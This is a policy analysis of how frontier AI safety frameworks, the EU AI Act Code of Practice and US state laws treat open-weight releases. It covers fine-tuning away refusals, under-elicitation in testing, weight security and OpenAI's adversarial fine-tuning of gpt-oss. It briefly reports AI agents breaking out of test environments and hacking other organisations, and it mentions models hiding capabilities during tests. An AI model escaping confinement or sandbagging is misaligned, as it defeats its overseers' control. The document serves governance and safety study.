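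Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it does when assessing the risk, and says that evaluations therefore have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. The concern is strongest for open weights, because outsiders can use every method that the developer has and can keep trying for years. Google DeepMind could have included fine-tuning as one way to make evaluations conservative, but it didn't.

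Its rules on when to test also make no special provision for publishing weights. The company carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Publishing the weights of a previously hosted model would change what attackers can do with it without changing its benchmark scores. The company would still have to review the residual risk of the new deployment if the model had already reached a threshold, but the framework does not require it to check whether fine-tuning would push a model that had fallen just short over the threshold.

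Many open-weight models may not be subject to these rules. Google DeepMind defines frontier models as ones whose general capabilities are near or above those of other Google models, and a small Gemma model may be well below the current Gemini. For models behind the frontier, the company "may" run a lighter check, based on size, origin and general benchmark results, to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. As with Meta's definition, a developer could exempt a model based on what it can do before anyone fine-tunes it.

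Anthropic promises to report capability and alignment evaluations for each model that a Risk Report covers, and to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It doesn't say whether it tests models with their refusals intact or removed, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning as a test method. Earlier versions of its policy were more specific, according to the change log. The original 2023 policy included a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. The current policy includes neither the original figures nor that requirement.

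Anthropic may well test models that don't refuse, by using helpful-only versions and fine-tuning them, and a Risk Report could describe this. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to do so. Written requirements matter because elicitation can fall short even at a developer that takes it seriously. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities to be low.

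### What the rules on stolen weights imply

A developer that never publishes its weights still has to consider what would happen if someone stole them. The thief could modify them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Anthropic's rules on theft are therefore the closest it comes to a position on published weights.

Google DeepMind wants dangerous models secured because releasing or tampering with the weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Someone could then use any dangerous capabilities the model has. This is also the main argument for testing an open-weight model without its safeguards, but Google DeepMind uses it only to explain why it secures weights.

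Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use a RAND scale to set the level of protection. The scale grades security by the strength of the attackers it should stop.

| Capability | Developer | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Severe uplift in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | Google DeepMind | Level 2, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | Google DeepMind | Level 3 |
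| Full automation of AI research teams | Google DeepMind | Level 4 |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic, for the whole industry | Roughly level 4 |

The levels in this table depend partly on who is likely to attempt a theft, so they do not rank how dangerous each capability would be in a published model. Google DeepMind says that a leak of weights with serious weapons capability could be highly damaging. But it recommends a fairly modest level of security, because the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. An open-weight release would give those people the model, so the reasoning that justifies moderate protection against theft is also an argument against publication.

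Anthropic made a similar judgement in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. It wrote in its policy's change log that the weapons scenario behind the standard involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's refusals across many questions, was more likely than theft to cause this. Publishing the weights would also give many users access to an unguarded model once one person had removed the refusals and shared the result. Anthropic had no reason to discuss that route for models it did not intend to publish.

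The weights are also much less likely to become public through theft than through deliberate publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 3% chance of getting past a developer's security and stealing a model's weights, and a 25% chance of posting them online if it does. The chance that the weights become public is then 0.75%, compared with 100% if the developer publishes them. A developer could reasonably accept the smaller risk and reject the larger one for the same model, so its willingness to operate with imperfect security is weak evidence about whether it should publish.

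Some differences between a planned release and a theft favour the release. A developer that plans a release can filter the training data, choose a less capable model and warn defenders beforehand, whereas a thief would take the most useful model available. Defenders would also have the published model. Google DeepMind expects that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage if someone stole a model with strong hacking skills, and this argument should apply at least as well to a planned release. The argument is much weaker for biology, where the company notes that defences against some threats are hard to build. An open-weight release also benefits research and ordinary users, which a theft mostly doesn't.

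The comparison also shows a weakness in how developers test hosted models. A capable thief could fine-tune stolen weights, so a developer that worries about theft has a reason to fine-tune a model before deciding how much security it needs. OpenAI makes fine-tuning depend on the access it expects attackers to have, and theft is presumably not expected access. This could be circular, because the tests that determine how well the weights are protected would assume that nobody steals them. The invented model from the first section scored 50% as a helpful-only model and 66% after fine-tuning for skill, against a threshold of 60%. If the developer planned to host it, the testers would skip the fine-tuning and rate it below the threshold. The developer would then not have to give the weights the stronger protection required above the threshold, even though a thief could fine-tune the model to exceed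 it.

If a developer thinks a model is so dangerous that its weights must be kept from well-resourced criminals, the theft rules suggest that it can't treat publishing the weights as safe, because those criminals could download them. To justify publication, the developer would need to show either that the benefits outweigh the danger or that the criminals already have something equally useful.

### Whether a published model could meet the higher requirements

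Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show that the safeguards do this for malicious users, OpenAI can argue that users are unable to elicit the capability, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It must address each plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these arguments.

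Neither monitoring nor trust works if anyone can download the model. OpenAI mentions "releasing weights" as something it could vary between users, which suggests it might share weights with vetted partners, but that is restricted access rather than an open-weight release.

The remaining argument is that users can't elicit the capability. In support, OpenAI lists refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks, and removing dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" (training the model to lose specific knowledge). For published weights, the argument has to hold against fine-tuning, which OpenAI's capability test for an open-weight release already includes. If that test rates the model High, the testers have elicited the dangerous capability themselves, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could then argue that attackers can't.

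There are two possible ways around this problem. The testers might have used a separate variant, made before OpenAI removed the dangerous knowledge, so the published version could be safer than its rating suggests. OpenAI would then need to fine-tune the published version as well. It could also argue that its testers had far more money and skill than any realistic attacker. This is hard to argue for the biological threshold, which concerns help to novices, because a novice can download a version that someone more skilled has already modified.

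OpenAI's suggested tests of safeguards include expert attempts to defeat them, public jailbreak contests and measurements of how often jailbreaks succeed in use, but not fine-tuning attacks. The list is only illustrative, however, and the general rule about plausible known routes to harm should still cover fine-tuning, which is clearly such a route when weights are public.

Security is a second obstacle. OpenAI requires security controls for High models in all three areas, and says their "access must be strictly limited". Taken literally, this rules out publication. In AI self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard listed at High, so an open-weight release would remove it. In OpenAI's companion framework, however, the controls protect "unreleased model weights". On that wording, publishing a model wouldn't breach the controls, because they would stop applying to it.

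If a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it plans to release the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI added isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights while it was still deciding on Astra's rating. These controls restrict access to the weights, which an open-weight release would make public. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI describes its current defences as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Of these, only alignment is part of the weights, and users of an open-weight release could remove it with further training.

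OpenAI never states that it will not publish a High or Critical model. Its rules come close to implying this but leave room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board may reverse those decisions.

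When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, mitigations must reduce the residual risk of an external deployment to an acceptable level, and the weights must have adequate security. As an explicit exception, security can be adequate if the company decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The change log for version 3.1 doesn't mention this exception, so it doesn't show when the company introduced it.

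The exception waives only the security requirement, so the condition on residual risk still applies. The suggested safeguards are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and paying people who report flaws. Nearly all of these need a hosted model. Safety training does come with the weights, but the company says it may consider how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate its mitigations, which is close to certain when the weights are published. It also says public deployments may carry more risk than small private ones. An honest assessment of these factors would block most releases above a threshold, unless other developers' models made the additional risk small.

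The exception applies even at the top of the scale, to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 security for these models and warns that unrestricted access to them could be catastrophic. Residual risk would still have to be acceptable before the company deployed such a model, but the security clause could still allow it to publish the weights if it thinks the benefits are large enough. The company gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and an internal body makes the decision. One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

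Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, or measures at least as strong, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and are at least as robust as its original ones, and controls on who may use the model without the classifiers. Although Anthropic never says so, this plan would prevent an open-weight release of such a model, because users could run it without the classifiers.

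Its recommendations for the industry have a gap at the same point. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are presumably the apps and services through which customers use a model. Someone who downloads weights with the developer's permission isn't stealing them, and may not be using a product surface either. The recommendation is obviously meant to cover this person, since the harm would be the same, but an open-weight developer that adopted Anthropic's wording could argue that it didn't have to address the risk from permitted downloads.

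Anthropic's reporting rules would make it somewhat harder to publish the weights of a model it already hosts. Anthropic has promised to keep to the mitigations described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes, and to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Publishing the weights would mean giving up the classifiers, which would be such a change. But Anthropic might not have to explain the change before the release, because its promise of an extra analysis between Risk Reports applies when it deploys a significantly more capable model and doesn't mention publishing the weights of an existing one.

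### When a competitor releases first

All three frameworks make some of the company's obligations depend on what other developers do. These clauses matter for open weights because one developer's release makes a capability permanently available to everyone.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | The level of safeguards in the affected area | The security level, and the estimate of added misuse risk | The case for going ahead with a model |
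| Must the company say so publicly? | Yes | No such condition | Yes, in a Risk Report, with possible redactions |
| Must it stay more protective than the competitor? | Yes | No | No general rule |
| Additional approval | None specified | None specified | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI has the strictest clause on responding to other developers' releases. It may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". If a competitor published the weights of a High model with only refusals for protection, OpenAI couldn't respond by publishing an equivalent model, because its safeguards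 would be no better. It could relax some filters on a hosted model and still have much stronger safeguards. It could perhaps also publish a model with more durable protection, such as filtered training data, if it could show that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

But OpenAI also considers other companies' models in its ordinary decisions. "Baseline risk from other deployments" is one of the factors the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead to this factor. A lenient reader could therefore use it to reach much the same result without announcing anything, though the stricter clause would then have little purpose.

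A model reaches OpenAI's High biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It can therefore reach High even if similar models are already available for download. Competitors' releases affect only what OpenAI must do about a High rating.

Google DeepMind is more permissive. It may treat security as adequate if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks. Open weights have no protection against copying, so once a comparable open-weight model exists, any level of security, even none, meets this standard. The company probably had hosted competitors in mind, but it doesn't exclude open-weight models, and it says elsewhere that higher security has limited benefit when similar public models have weaker protection.

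A competitor's release can also help Google DeepMind meet its other condition. In misuse cases, Google DeepMind says that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the marginal risk of its own deployment is likely low. The company could therefore satisfy both conditions for publishing a dangerous model largely by citing another developer's model. For AI research capabilities, it compares itself with others only on security, and the factors it lists for judging residual risk don't include other public models.

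The strength of this argument depends on what "similarly capable" means. The lack of a fine-tuning rule also matters here, because two models with the same score as released may respond very differently to fine-tuning on dangerous material. Google DeepMind would have to fine-tune both models to find out whether its release added little risk, and it doesn't say that it would.

Anthropic uses marginal risk mainly to justify continuing when the industry is already creating high risk. It must then describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others have already created. These rules don't directly relax the ASL-3 protections, because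 Anthropic says it expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do.

A competitor's open-weight release could affect Anthropic's promise to delay more capable models. Anthropic will match its competitors' safety measures, and delay development and deployment until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" here means reaching Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If one competitor published the weights of such a model and couldn't make that case, the condition would fail and this promise would no longer bind Anthropic. A separate promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, but the competitor's release would end that as well.

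## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws require

Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their own frameworks and can change them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models also have legal duties under the AI Act, whether or not they publish the weights. Following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to meet those duties. Developers who sign it agree to bring out a model's capabilities in evaluations at least as well as realistic attackers could, which should include fine-tuning if the weights are published. But the Code lists fine-tuning only as an example, and each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

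### Which open-weight models the AI Act covers

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, under which a model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the repository, has to comply with the rules for models.

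Open-source models are exempt from some of these rules. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators, which would include how they tested the model and what they found. They also don't have to provide information to companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

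Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer can't charge for any of this, restrict the model to research, or require companies with many users to buy a separate licence. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that forbid dangerous uses, although these presumably wouldn't stop someone from using the model to build a weapon.

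A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption, whatever its licence. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Meta's framework uses a figure ten times higher, so the EU's compute criterion should cover many more open-weight models. A model with 42 billion active parameters would reach the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training text, by the rule of thumb from the section on Meta.

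A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can still argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, since the Act defines systemic risk by reference to those models. The Commission expects the most advanced models to become more capable over time, so an open-weight model that trails the best closed models might escape the stricter rules, even if it can do things that worried regulators a year earlier. The developer has to provide the evidence, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

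The Commission's way of counting operations may also leave some capable small models outside the stricter rules. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one must count the computing power used to generate any non-public training data, but not the computing power used to train the large model. The small model could inherit dangerous skills and stay far below 10^25 operations. The Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as the same model, which might bring some distilled versions back under the stricter rules, but it doesn't say how this applies to a newly trained model that imitates a larger one.

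Outsiders who fine-tune a published model rarely take on the developer's duties. The Commission's rough test is whether they used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If the model has 42 billion active parameters, fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 42 billion × 10 million operations, or 2.5 × 10^18, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

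The Commission set the line there partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such heavy modification would change the systemic risk. The Commission doesn't say so, but this suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of lighter modification and cover them in its own assessment. That is a good argument for fine-tuning a model before publishing its weights, and it applies equally to developers that haven't signed the Code.

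### Who signed the Code

The testing rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and a statement by the drafters, who expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

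The Code is a voluntary way to meet legal duties that apply whether or not a developer signs it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Samwald and colleagues point out that following it isn't conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The Commission says such a developer may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

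Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, suggested that the EU's approach to regulation was flawed. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI either. Several of the largest publishers of open weights have therefore not promised to follow the Safety and Security chapter, though the Act still applies to any of their models that pose systemic risk in the EU.

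Mistral AI's signature matters more than most because the company relies heavily on open weights and was on METR's list of companies without a published framework. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the Code commits it to writing a framework and giving regulators an unredacted copy. The public may see less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

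### How thoroughly signatories must test

Where the context calls for it, the chapter's definition of "model" requires signatories to consider the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. A developer that tested only the safety-trained version would be ignoring part of this definition.

Fine-tuning appears by name in only a few of the rules.

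| Part of the chapter | Does it mention fine-tuning as something testers should do? |
|---|---|
| Choice of evaluation methods | No. The examples include question sets, simulated attacks and studies of how much a model helps people. |
| Elicitation | As an example, but testers must at least match what relevant misusers could do. |
| Tests of safeguards | As an example of an attack. |
| Access for testing teams | No, but the access may include what testers need for fine-tuning. |
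| External evaluators | Not separately. The elicitation rule applies to them too. |
| Release strategy as a source of risk | No. A related entry covers "adversarial removal of guardrails". |
| Safety margin | No. Developers must allow for under-elicitation. |
| Monitoring after release | No. |

The rule on elicitation is the most important for open weights. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model's abilities and to prevent the model from hiding them during a test. The examples are more computing power at test time, adjusted rate limits, better scaffolding and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares this rule with the practices of eight developers, also lists fine-tuning as an example. Because fine-tuning is an example and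 not a requirement, a developer could leave it out if its other techniques were good enough.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario they study. Misuse actors can fine-tune an open-weight model, and testers who never do so will struggle to match them, so in practice this rule probably requires fine-tuning for most misuse scenarios.

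The chapter doesn't specify whether fine-tuning should remove refusals, add skills or both. Its definition of elicitation suggests both, because the aim is to measure the full range of capabilities that someone can likely attain. The chapter doesn't set a minimum number of training examples or a compute budget, but it ties the effort to realistic attackers, which is more demanding than OpenAI's brief reference to fine-tuning or Meta's "attempt to upper bound" a model's capabilities.

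How much testing is needed depends largely on the scenario, which the developer writes. A developer that imagines a novice working alone with a laptop might conclude that a few prompts are enough. If the novice works with a machine-learning engineer, the testers would need to train the model substantially. For an open-weight model, testing should include fine-tuning even when the novice works alone, because the novice can download a copy that an engineer has already modified. The Code of Practice calls only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, so a developer could overlook this possibility.

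The rule also fills gaps in some companies' own frameworks. Anthropic dropped its promise to match the elicitation efforts of potential adversaries, and Google DeepMind's framework never mentioned fine-tuning by testers. By signing the Code, both companies made a similar promise for models with systemic risk in the EU.

Signatories must also test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect people to use with it. This includes setups that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. A developer about to publish a coding model should therefore test it with popular agent software, even if it doesn't plan to offer such software itself.

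Testing teams must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, its gradients (the signals used to adjust weights during training) and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This rule doesn't require developers to make a helpful-only version if they don't already have one, but testers with access to gradients could remove the model's refusals themselves.

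Teams need adequate resources as much as they need access, including enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This seems reasonable for a test that relies on prompts, but it could be tight if the team also has to collect specialist data, fine-tune the model, find out why the first attempt failed and try again.

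Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time under the same rules. This is especially valuable before an open-weight release, because the developer can still withhold the weights if evaluators find a problem, whereas after release evaluators can only warn people about it.

A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It is also exempt if it searches early, such as through the suggested public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is fairly easy to qualify for, since evaluators with expertise in both biology and fine-tuning are presumably scarce.

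### Safeguards, release and monitoring

The chapter lists "release and distribution strategies" among possible sources of systemic risk. Developers should also consider how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails, how many people might misuse it and whether the damage would be hard to reverse. All of these suggest that publishing a model's weights increases risk, so developers shouldn't simply apply an assessment of a hosted model to a downloadable version. But the list doesn't specify how much each factor should count.

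The rule on safeguards is more definite. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer will release the model. Jailbreak tests alone might be enough for a hosted model, but a developer can't properly take an open-weight release into account without considering fine-tuning attacks, which the release makes easy. If the developer relies on refusals to keep the risk acceptable, it should fine-tune the model and check whether it still refuses.

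The amount of safeguard testing depends on how far the developer relies on the safeguard. A developer could assume that users will remove the model's refusals through further training, and argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without them. It would then have little reason to test how well the refusals resist attack, but it would need a very thorough capability test. This is a sound way to assess published weights, and it avoids the ambiguity in Meta's refusal thresholds.

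One suggested safeguard is to delay publishing the weights. A developer could first offer the model to vetted users or through its own servers, then gradually widen access if monitoring finds no serious problems. This may reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change or withdraw the model. But if customers can't fine-tune the hosted model, their use won't show what attackers could do with the weights, so the delay doesn't replace fine-tuning tests.

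Signatories also have to monitor a model after release. Some of the suggested methods, such as analysing logs, work only where someone collects the data. A developer can still watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use a downloaded model. It can also accept incident reports, pay people who find flaws and work with outside researchers. These methods may detect a popular uncensored version, but they would probably miss a small group using a private copy.

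The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights automatically provides access to the first. If the developer has an unpublished helpful-only version, it would still have to arrange access to it, perhaps through a private connection. Evaluators could make their own version from the public weights, but that would take time and money.

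Further training, better tools or more computing power can materially change what a model can do. If such a change undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report, which explains that case to regulators. A researcher could therefore trigger an update by fine-tuning an open-weight model and finding a new dangerous skill.

The requirements are less clear when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete any resulting update, and the assessment behind it, before the changed version reaches the market. The better reading is that publishing the weights also requires a new assessment, because the original case for releasing the model probably relied on safeguards that publication removes. A developer might still argue that nothing has changed, since the weights are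 the same.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A model can get lighter treatment under the EU Code of Practice if it is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier model, which the Code calls a "safe reference model". The developer then doesn't have to use external evaluators for the risk in question or give evaluators free access to the model after release. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reports. It still has to assess the model itself.

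The earlier model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the EU market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its developer completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent regulators a Model Report.
2. The signatory knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

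The second condition explains why open-weight models can serve as references. The Code of Practice presumes that a developer knows its own models well enough. It presumes this for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, "including the model parameters". A developer is unlikely to get this information for a rival's hosted model, but it can download an open-weight model and run any tests it likes. The weights alone might not be enough, because publishers often withhold training data and details of their safety work.

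The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not foresee a materially different risk scenario, or know of a difference in capabilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must also add a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

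None of these steps mentions fine-tuning. Suppose the new model and the reference both score 50% on a biology benchmark without refusals, but after the same fine-tuning, the reference scores 54% and the new model 66%. A developer that never fine-tuned them wouldn't know about this difference. The safety margin should cover some of this uncertainty, but a developer that plans to publish weights would do much better to fine-tune both models.

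The developer of a hosted reference model may have judged its risk acceptable because filters block dangerous answers. If the developer then releases the weights of a second model with the same capabilities, users can run it without the filters. The second model shouldn't qualify, because its safeguards are clearly different. An open-weight reference suits a planned open-weight release much better, because people can remove the safeguards from both.

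The reference model must itself pose an acceptable risk, so it isn't enough that people can already download an equally capable model. But for models released before 10 July 2025, nobody has to show this through a full assessment. For example, DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, meets the date condition. These older models are now far behind the frontier, so they are mainly useful as references for smaller or weaker releases. A developer with a more capable model needs a newer reference whose own developer has completed the full assessment process.

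The Code's security rules also exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and a signatory's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes them. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe for the exemption to apply, so a risky open-weight release by one developer could lower the security required of others. It wouldn't by itself allow them to publish their own models' weights.

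### The developer decides how much risk is acceptable

Signatories to the Code can release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. To decide this, they define "risk tiers", which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also decide which safeguards each tier needs. METR's (2025) template for a framework that follows the Code leaves the tiers for signatories to define.

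The Code requires developers to set their own thresholds. It doesn't specify a score at which they must keep weights private, and it has no separate tier for open-weight releases. Two developers could test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions on publication and both follow the Code, if each could justify its criteria. This is understandable, since the drafters wanted rules that would work for many kinds of model and risk, but it leaves the most important decision about an open-weight release to the company that wants to publish.

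The main constraint on that decision is a mandatory safety margin, which must allow for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. All three are larger concerns when anyone can modify the model, so the margin should be wider for published weights. The Code does not specify the margin's size. In the first section's invented example, a five-point margin would have lowered the threshold from 60% to 55%, and the developer could still have published the weights because the helpful-only model scored 50%.

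If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw it, as necessary, and then assess it again. For open-weight models, only the steps taken before release are fully effective.

The developer must justify its decision in the Model Report. It must describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, include random samples of the test results and explain its safety margins. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's capabilities. These two estimates might reasonably differ widely for a hosted service. For an open-weight release, the second is much closer to what attackers could do, and a developer that relied on the first would have to explain why to regulators. Outsiders would usually see a high-level summary at most.

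### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

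The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model from the market. A recall would be powerful against a hosted service, but with open weights it could only end official downloads and perhaps get European companies to stop offering the model. Published weights are easier for regulators to examine, however. The Commission's AI Office, which carries out evaluations, could download a model and fine-tune it without waiting for the developer to provide access. A rule on how developers must grant access for the Commission's own evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

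The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Borak reports that the requests had been sent by 26 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another covered copyright and training data.

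The Commission sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It also sent them guidance on how external evaluations should work. If that guidance recommends fine-tuning open-weight models, developers could find it harder to treat fine-tuning as just one option among several.

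Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. These may be the first formal investigations, and they may clarify how the Commission judges a poor risk assessment, but they are unlikely to settle which version of an open-weight model a developer has to test.

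### The three US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so it includes open-weight releases. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and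 report critical incidents within 72 hours. SB 315 is similar and takes effect at about the same time. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 doesn't specify which version of a model developers must test or require testers to fine-tune it, and neither do the New York and Illinois duties described here. An Illinois auditor could presumably criticise a developer for skipping a fine-tuning test that its framework promised, but would have less basis to object if the framework never mentioned one.

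## OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment on gpt-oss and METR's review

None of the European or American rules explicitly requires a developer to fine-tune a model before publishing its weights. OpenAI did so before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It is the fullest published account of a developer taking the attacker's role before a release. METR and other outsiders reviewed the method during the work, and METR published its own account in October 2025.

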